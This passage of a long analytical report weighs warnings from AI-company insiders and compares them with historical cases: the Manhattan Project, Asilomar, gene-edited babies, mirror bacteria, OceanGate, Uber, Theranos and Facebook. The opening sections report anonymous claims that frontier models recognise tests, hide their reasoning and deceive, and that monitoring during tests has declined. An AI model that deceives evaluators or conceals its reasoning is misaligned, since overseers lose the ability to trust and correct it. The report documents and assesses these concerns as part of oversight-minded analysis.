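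The sources disagreed about the solution. Some believed researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and feared that they would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

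Outsiders can confirm part of this account. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic clearly has a stronger model than it sells. The claims about deception are harder to assess because the sources are anonymous and the test results are secret. "Many employees" could mean half the staff or a few dozen people. Still, Pachocki had publicly described a similar decline in monitoring at OpenAI in September, which makes the anonymous claims more believable.

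Some people at the companies would like to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built on them. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, supports that. The public would also know less, because California's requirement that companies publish risk assessments doesn't cover purely internal models. Outsiders would depend even more on employees who are willing to talk.

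### New facts, known facts and forecasts

These warnings contain information that was new to the people who heard it, information that was already public, and predictions or judgements. News reports tend to mix the three together.

| Case | New facts | Facts already public | Forecasts and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | How Google handled a critical paper | Bias and energy use of language models | Larger models would increase the harm |
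| Kokotajlo | OpenAI's exit agreement | None of importance | OpenAI would not handle AGI responsibly |
| Leike | His team lacked computing power | The promise of 20% | OpenAI put products ahead of safety |
| "Right to Warn" letter | Very few | The secrecy terms | Risks up to human extinction |
| Beiermeister | Her internal objections, through the press | The plan for an adult mode | Safeguards for minors would fail |
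| Coxon | How often staff discuss the risks | Models recognise tests | Humanity will probably lose control of AI |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Their accounts of the dismissals, which OpenAI disputes | METR's investigation | Staff will be afraid to speak |
| Two unnamed OpenAI employees | Poor monitoring during tests, reported to executives | None of importance | Not reported |
| November 2026 account | Models that hide their reasoning, from unnamed sources | Companies hold stronger models than they sell | Future models may never be safe to release |

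Public attention is a poor guide to how much an insider has revealed. Coxon's case is the best known but contains few new facts, while the two employees with the most useful technical warning remain anonymous. Insiders have direct knowledge of contracts, budgets and test results, but their jobs help much less in predicting whether humanity will lose control of systems that nobody has built yet, because that also depends on future research, governments and competitors.

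An insider's forecast can be much weaker evidence than a leaked test result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that frontier AI poses a catastrophic danger. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that some insider will resign and warn about the danger if it is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the companies employ thousands of people and many of them were worried about AI before they joined. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the outsider should raise the estimate from 5% to about 7%. A leaked test result that was 12 times as likely if the danger was real would raise it from 5% to about 39%.

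In the earlier example about when to regulate, where a late rule averts half of the loss, acting immediately was the better choice only if the probability of danger was above about 9%. The test result would change that decision, but the resignation would not. Someone who thinks insiders rarely raise false alarms would choose a number well below 60% and would be right to give the resignation more weight.

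The insiders who speak out are also a biased sample of those who know about the risks. An employee who thinks the risks are under control has no reason to resign publicly over them. Several of those who did warn went on working at frontier companies. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter and still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees who signed it, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. They may believe that they can do more good from the inside, but they evidently consider at least some such work defensible.

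The record is also biased in the other direction, because OpenAI's exit agreements kept an unknown number of critics quiet for years, and unvested shares and the fear of dismissal probably still do. So the number of public warnings is a poor measure of how many employees are worried. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run independently of the companies, would be a better one, though it would still only measure opinion.

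## Historical case reports: scientists who warned about their own research

Nobody yet knows whether the gravest warnings from inside AI companies are right. Scientists in other fields have also warned about their own or their colleagues' research, in some cases decades ago, so we can see what followed. In one case, researchers around the world stopped the work when their colleagues asked them to. In another, the work continued and produced the atomic bombs that destroyed two cities.

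### The atomic bomb

In early June 1945 the United States was a few weeks from testing its first atomic bomb. The Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb, had largely finished its main work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how a briefing there on 2 June about the conclusions of a government committee on the bomb prompted a burst of activity. Nine days later seven of the scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report.

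Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. They warned that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" unless nations agreed to prevent it, with inspectors to check compliance. A surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for other nations to trust the United States when it proposed such an agreement. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island instead. If an agreement seemed hopeless, they added, the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible to lengthen its lead.

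The Chicago group was about right that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years later. But the group also expected it to take ten years to build a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, and the bomb tested in New Mexico five weeks later was about that powerful. The group had access to military secrets but had not designed the bomb, which was the job of a laboratory at Los Alamos, and its mistake shows that even insiders can be badly wrong about another laboratory's work.

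Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, was among the advisers who found the report's recommendations unpersuasive. They had some reason for doubt, since a demonstration might have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved, and there were very few bombs to spare.

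Leo Szilard, one of the seven, tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Another 69 people at the laboratory signed it. The petition passed through two officials to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves didn't forward it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, until August. Stimson was abroad, an assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

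Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date each one left the project. Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but many people left after the war anyway, and the lists don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

The scientists had almost no means of restraining the work. One government paid for all of it, decided who could talk to whom, and could prosecute anyone who went to the press. The small number of laboratories made the project easier to control, but the people in control wanted the bomb. The case is an exception to the common assumption that a technology is easier to restrain when only a few laboratories can produce it. The scientists had worked quickly because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued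 after Germany surrendered. Safety tests could not have settled the argument, because the bomb was meant to cause harm.

The scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. In late 1945 many of them lobbied against a bill they thought would give the army too much control over atomic energy. Congress passed a rival bill, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put reactors and bomb material under a civilian commission and imposed strict secrecy. It bound only the United States, whereas Franck's group had wanted a treaty. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control that same year. Nobody can tell whether a demonstration on a barren island would have changed the Soviet response, since spies had already told Stalin about the bomb.

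Manhattan Project officials released an altered version of the Franck Report in 1946. The scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, but a censor changed "million" to "thousand".

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two species and have bacteria copy the result. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

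In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

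The 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause for six months had thousands of signatures, but no major lab paused. The biologists' letter had only eleven, though the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the AI letter. The biologists also asked for much less. A laboratory could postpone the two types of experiment and continue nearly all its other work, whereas an AI company that stopped training stronger models would have given up its main business.

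The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 well over a hundred scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, mainly weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

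The guidelines were enforceable without a new law because a scientist who ignored them could lose a public grant. Private companies were not bound by the guidelines but mostly followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to cover private laboratories but passed none.

Scientists could also study the danger safely. In a high-security laboratory, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus not known to harm people. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other researchers showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

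For most of the experiments, the warning was a false alarm. But Berg and his co-signatories had asked for time to find out how large the risk was, without predicting a disaster. Other scientists found out within a few years, and the losses were fairly small. Some researchers spent longer under strict rules than they needed to, which was a real setback, but a much smaller one than an epidemic would have been.

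### The dispute over Asilomar

Many critics of Asilomar object less to the caution than to who exercised it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. A few lawyers and some journalists attended the conference, but nearly all the participants were scientists, and nobody represented laboratory cleaners or people who lived near the laboratories.

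The organisers also limited the agenda to how to stop dangerous organisms from escaping, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings. This choice affected who seemed qualified to decide. Microbiologists are the obvious people to solve a containment problem, but they have no special authority on whether parents should be able to choose their children's genes.

The organisers' best defence is that they had to act quickly. They had less than four days to reach agreement among people who were free to resume their experiments if the meeting failed. A debate about the whole future of genetics would probably have produced no rules. They had announced the possible danger themselves, in a journal anybody could read, and they let reporters into the meeting. The NIH, a public body, then wrote the guidelines.

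Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, suggest that the scientists could have involved the public sooner. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, spent months hearing evidence. The panel recommended that the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond those of the NIH. This delayed some researchers by several months, but it showed that ordinary people could follow the technical argument and reach a sensible conclusion. Scientists were the right people to call the first halt, since hardly anyone else knew there was a reason for one, but they had a weaker claim to decide by themselves when it should end.

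### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 reporters revealed that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had altered the genes of human embryos, and that twin girls had been born from them. The experiment used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect immune cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already wash the virus out of sperm, so the children gained little. They also risked mutations from cuts in the wrong places, which they could pass on to their own children.

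Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) reports that He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew of the experiment beforehand or suspected it. They included scientists, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Several objected in private, but none raised a public alarm.

Some thought private advice was enough. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent more than half an hour explaining to He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had persuaded him. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, hoped a friendly relationship would prevent "foolish behavior". Neither knew the trial had already begun. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor, advised against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. The hospital named on the approval form later said the signatures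 were probably forged.

The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. He replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk without meeting a real medical need, and that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotechnology company.

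In *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, Kofler (2019) reports that scientists who later discussed their silence said they had been unsure what He Jiankui really intended. That is a reasonable excuse for someone who had heard only vague plans, but a poor one for someone who had heard of a pregnancy. Still, by April, a public warning would have drawn the world's attention to a pregnant woman who had done nothing wrong. It was also unclear whom to tell, since a biologist in California who suspected a colleague in Shenzhen had no international office to call.

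A warning would have been most useful in January, before any edited embryo had led to a pregnancy. Even in April, it might have prevented the second pregnancy, which was still at an early stage when He Jiankui revealed it in November. A third child was born from that pregnancy.

Restraint was difficult because the technique was cheap and easy to use, as Newser's *US Nobelist Knew About Gene-Edited Babies* points out. Nearly every laboratory that could have done the experiment held back, but a single team was able to go ahead without them, and it did so in secret, with a chance to be the first in the world. Shenzhen had given He Jiankui a reported $6 million in start-up funding, under a plan to lure researchers back to China, and his business ventures had made him wealthy, so he probably depended less than most scientists on a funder who might have stopped the work. Researchers could study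 the risks safely in animals and in embryos that could not develop, and He Jiankui had done both. In early 2017 he even wrote that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible".

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, thinks leading scientists share the blame. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of this kind "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Hurlbut says the committee's report failed to draw a clear enough line. He sees it as a product of the Asilomar habit of letting a small group of experts decide how society should govern science. The biologist Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, replied that this was "straining the facts", because the committee had also called for government regulation and He Jiankui had ignored its conditions. Another committee member, the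 bioethicist Alta Charo, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped him.

Charo is probably right that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who told her that he had met all the criteria. But it might have changed what the other sixty people did, because it is easier to report someone for breaking a simple ban than for misjudging conditions that the committee itself called "necessarily vague".

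Chinese guidelines already prohibited such experiments, but set no serious penalty. In December 2019, after the three children had been born, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment to China's criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison. A World Health Organization committee called for a registry of research on human gene editing, and in 2021 recommended a way for people to report dangerous or illegal work confidentially.

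### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

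In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. The viruses and many of the predators that normally control bacteria might also leave it alone, and it could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

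They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria and that governments prevent the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on work with single mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

Some of the signatories were arguing against their own plans. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell. This makes the warning more credible, though the sacrifice was modest. Restraint was easier because, by the signatories' own account, mirror bacteria had few foreseeable uses and chemists could make mirror molecules in other ways.

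The danger is hard to test safely, because a mirror bacterium weakened for study might evolve out of its weakness, or somebody might remove the safeguards. Researchers can instead expose immune cells and animals to single mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, while David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, cites others in which short mirror fragments of protein provoked strong immune responses in animals. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) adds that Perrin expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria and considers drug-resistant germs the greater danger. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for safe experiments that could help settle the question.

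By mid-2025 the known attempts had stopped. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against it after another meeting at Asilomar. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The two accounts may refer to different times, and neither could reveal a secret project.

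Governments responded unusually fast. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It came 19 months after the warning and probably at least a decade before anyone could create one. Like the DNA guidelines of 1976, the policy works through grants, and it notes that stopping privately funded research of this kind would require further legislation. 80,000 Hours quotes estimates of $500 million to $1 billion for making mirror life from today's starting point, which is beyond most groups but not beyond governments or the largest companies.

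The policy also names mirror organisms but not the components that could lead to them. Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Some want to use it to manufacture drugs, while others think it would remove one of the last big obstacles to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, argues for setting the limit well short of the final danger, so that slightly exceeding it does not cause a disaster.

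Rivalry between countries has so far played little part, and Kalra and colleagues want to keep it that way. They advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying. They argue that a mirror bacterium would threaten its owner as much as anyone else. Matthew Nicotra, one of Kalra's co-authors, also signed the original warning, so their strategy is not an independent check on the science.

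### What four chosen cases cannot establish

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Gene-edited babies | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | One government project | A modest number of laboratories | Many laboratories | Nobody yet |
| Who paid | Government | Mostly public funders | Not fully known | Public funders, in the past |
| Secrecy | Extreme | Little | High | Little, as far as anyone knows |
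| Rivalry | Between nations at war | Between scientists | To be first | Little so far |
| Safe tests of the danger | Beside the point | Yes | Partly | Only on single molecules |
| What happened | Two cities destroyed, then an arms race | A pause, then rules that the NIH relaxed | Three births, then a stricter law | Known attempts stopped |

Open research, public funders and little rivalry occur together in the two cases in this table where scientists held back, so we can't tell which of them mattered. With only four cases and at least five differences between them, many explanations would fit. Public funding gave the NIH a way to enforce caution, but it also paid for the atomic bomb, so it doesn't guarantee restraint.

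These episodes are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Historians remember Szilard's petition because of what happened at Hiroshima. An ignored warning about a danger that never arrived would leave little trace, as would a quiet decision to drop a risky experiment. The four cases therefore can't show how often scientists' warnings are right, or how often other scientists listen.

None of these cases shows people holding back for long from something both very dangerous and very profitable. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months' work over a hazard that turned out to be small, and the mirror-life researchers gave up something they couldn't yet build and that had few uses. Frontier AI companies would have to give up far more, and they compete with one another and rely mostly on private money. In these respects they are more like firms whose employees warned about products already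 on sale than like the scientists at Asilomar.

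## Historical case reports: employees who warned about products in a regulatory gap

David Lochridge, Robbie Miller, Erika Cheung and Frances Haugen each worked for a company with a new product that they came to believe was endangering people. Investigators, courts or legislators later examined all four companies, so much more of the evidence is public than in the AI cases. Lochridge, Miller and Haugen warned about products that existing rules covered badly or not at all. But Cheung, who worked for the blood-testing company Theranos, complained to an agency that could inspect its laboratory and check the work against written standards.

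### OceanGate and the Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles usually have metal hulls, but the Titan's was a carbon-fibre tube glued to titanium ends, and nobody had much experience of how such a hull would age.

Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot. In December 2017 he began inspecting the Titan before his team took it over from the engineers. His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he met with Stockton Rush, the chief executive, for two hours and argued for more tests of the hull. Rush recorded the conversation. Four days later OceanGate fired him, and wrote in the termination letter that he and Rush were "at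 an impasse" over the hull. These dates come from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, under a law that forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. OSHA could investigate his dismissal, but the Coast Guard had authority over the vessel. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case, but a forensic search years later found that the email had never arrived. Lochridge didn't contact the Coast Guard himself. In June OceanGate sued him, accusing him of giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator had a large backlog and never started work on the evidence both sides sent in. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

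In May 2019, after several deep dives, a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull that Lochridge had inspected. OceanGate scrapped that hull without telling its waiting customers or any authority about the crack. It then built a second hull and tested it on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the Titanic in 2021. On 18 June 2023 the second hull imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

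Lochridge had objected to putting people in a carbon-fibre hull that nobody had tested properly, and OceanGate did that twice. He couldn't have known about flaws in the second hull, which didn't exist yet. He later testified that an accident had been "inevitable" (Michigan Public, 2025). That is easy to say afterwards, so the inspection report he wrote five years before the accident deserves more weight.

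OceanGate partly created the regulatory gap itself. American passenger-vessel rules already applied to any submersible carrying at least one paying passenger. But OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", took them down in international waters, and never registered the Titan with any country. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist told Rush that the planned trips would be illegal. The reservist said Rush answered that he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him.

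The Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, its inspectors knew little about the vessels, and it would certify passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet. Industry leaders told the investigating board that this limit held back legitimate operators and might have encouraged companies like OceanGate to ignore the rules. Opponents of early AI rules could fairly cite the depth limit as a technical rule that outlived its usefulness. It is a weaker argument for having no rules, because most of the industry voluntarily had independent bodies certify its deep-diving submersibles and had a good safety record.

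The board concluded that the deaths were preventable. It mainly blamed OceanGate's engineering, but also listed the firing of senior staff, which discouraged others from raising concerns. It called OSHA's failure to investigate in time a "missed opportunity", because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic trips. The Coast Guard had itself done nothing in the case it was investigating, which is a reason for some caution about its criticism of OSHA. But the board also criticised the Coast Guard's outdated guidance and lack of expertise, and the NTSB (2025), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, also found the American rules insufficient. OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared address that Coast Guard duty staff monitor, and the board wants a formal agreement between the two agencies (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard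 Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). OceanGate told reporters that it had cooperated with the investigation and had "wound down operations" (WBHM, *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*).

One insider delayed the Titan. OceanGate's first director of engineering testified that in early 2019 he refused to approve the first hull for Titanic dives because it was flexing too much and its sensors were giving worrying readings. Rush had to schedule more test dives, and the crack turned up during that period. Another former director told the board that even then Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks. The engineering director says he lost his job because he refused. Rush left the post empty for the 2023 season, so no engineer had the authority to refuse.

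### Uber's self-driving cars

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the head of the unit, other executives and company lawyers (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, 2018, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*). By his count, the test cars hit something every 15,000 miles. He complained that nobody had promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk, Smart Cities Dive reports. He thought some backup drivers were badly trained, and he wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*). Miller was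 about to leave for another job, according to Gizmodo Australia, so he had less to fear from his bosses than Lochridge did.

Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during tests. That left the braking to the backup driver, who was streaming a television show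 on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Uber's unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager who worked only on safety and no formal safety plan. It filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The investigators concluded that this cut had removed a safeguard.

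Miller had therefore identified one of the main weaknesses and suggested a cheap remedy, but his accident figures are harder to confirm. Investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the test cars in self-driving mode over about 18 months, mostly minor bumps from behind (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*). That is about two a month, whereas damage "nearly every other day" would mean about 14 incidents in February alone. Miller may have been counting damage in other cities, or while people were driving. An executive who doubted the figures could still have put the second person back while checking them.

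Arizona's then governor, Doug Ducey, who criticized Elon Musk's 2017 call for AI rules, had opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015. A company that kept a person in the car needed no special permit and didn't have to submit a safety plan. State bodies told the investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies. California had required permits since 2014. Uber refused to get one, so California revoked the registrations of its test cars in December 2016, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

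A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, because it required training and crash reports but allowed a single driver. Pennsylvania went further in 2018, after the Tempe crash, by asking for a second person or extra training on tests above 25 mph. Its officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced this guidance. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

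Uber said it regretted the crash and would "further prioritize safety" (WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*). It stopped road tests for nine months, set up a safety department and put a second person back in each car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

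Uber could have parked its cars the afternoon Miller sent his email, but no regulator could have received the email, investigated it and issued an order within five days. A better law would have had to work earlier, for example by requiring Uber to justify in autumn 2017 why one operator per car was enough.

### Theranos

Theranos advertised that it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Erika Cheung worked in its laboratory in Newark, California, for about six months and resigned in April 2014, worried that patients were getting unreliable results. In June 2015, after she had spoken to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, the company's lawyers sent her a letter threatening to sue.

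That September she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Theranos's finger-prick machines were new, and at the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally didn't review tests that a laboratory developed for its own use. But CMS's rules already required every laboratory to employ qualified staff, check the accuracy of its results and correct its errors, whatever equipment it used.

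| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2015 | Cheung complains to CMS; inspectors make a first visit within days |
| 15 October 2015 | The Wall Street Journal publishes its first critical story |
| 23 December 2015 | CMS completes its inspection |
| 25 January 2016 | CMS sends Theranos a list of deficiencies |
| 18 March 2016 | CMS rejects the company's corrections and threatens sanctions |
| 7 July 2016 | CMS revokes the laboratory's certificate and bans the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years |
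| April 2017 | Theranos settles |

CMS took about four months to give Theranos its findings and nine and a half to impose sanctions. The most serious finding was that the laboratory's blood tests, including those for clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy" (Dark Daily, 2016). Doctors use clotting results to set doses of blood thinners. CMS also found deficiencies in personnel and oversight (FDAnews, *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory*). It imposed the July penalties (Kokalitcheva, *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Banned From Operating a Lab*, 2016) under federal laboratory law older than the company (National Law Review, *Disruptor Meets Regulator, and Regulator Wins*, 2016). In the settlement, CMS dropped the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed not to run a laboratory for two years (The Scientist, *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*).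 The company closed in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

Cheung deserves only part of the credit for regulators' scrutiny of Theranos. In a letter to the company, CMS called its inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", so her complaint evidently mattered, but the laboratory was also due to renew its certificate, as laboratories must every two years. PBS's *Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos CEO, banned from operating medical laboratory for two years* (2016) links the inspection to the newspaper's investigation, though Cheung wrote to CMS four weeks before the first story. The FDA had also sent inspectors, who issued reports on Theranos in August and September 2015, according to G2 Intelligence's *Democratic Committee Leaders and CMS Present Latest Challenges to Theranos*.

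Regulators had missed earlier chances to find the problem. In *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou describes an inspection in December 2013 during which Theranos kept the inspector out of the room that held its own machines. A few months later another employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to New York's laboratory regulator under a false name, and an official replied that what he described would be a form of cheating on mandatory accuracy checks. Theranos went on testing patients for two more years. Inspectors already had a standard to apply and a right of entry, so Cheung's main contribution may have been to tell them where to look.

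### Facebook and Meta

Frances Haugen worked on election misinformation as a product manager at Facebook. She left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and The Wall Street Journal. The Journal began publishing stories based on them that September, and Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October.

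The documents about teenagers and Instagram, which Facebook owned, attracted the most attention. No American law limited the harm that a social network's design could do to teenagers' mental health, so Haugen had no such violation to report. Instead, she complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors about its problems. The SEC can punish a company for false statements to shareholders, but it has no power to make a product safer, and it has announced no penalty in response to her complaints. Some OpenAI employees later took their complaint to the SEC as well.

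On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, asked why a company that didn't care about such harms would pay people to study them. Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had not worked on this subject, but this mattered less because she was relying on slides that anyone could read, not on her own observations.

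The newspaper and Facebook each chose their denominators carefully. The newspaper reported that, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American ones traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that this was about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey. Both figures can be true, and 1% would be a great many people if it held for all of Instagram's young users. But a survey of this type can't show that Instagram caused the distress, because it records only what teenagers believed about their own feelings and has no comparison group that stayed off the app. The slides are much better evidence that the company knew many girls blamed Instagram, and that it had not told the public.

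An experiment can give better evidence of causation. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid some adult users to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with users who left for only one week, their mood improved by about 0.04 standard deviations for Instagram and 0.06 for Facebook. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. The results support the direction of Haugen's warning but suggest a modest average effect, and they don't show how Instagram affects users under 18.

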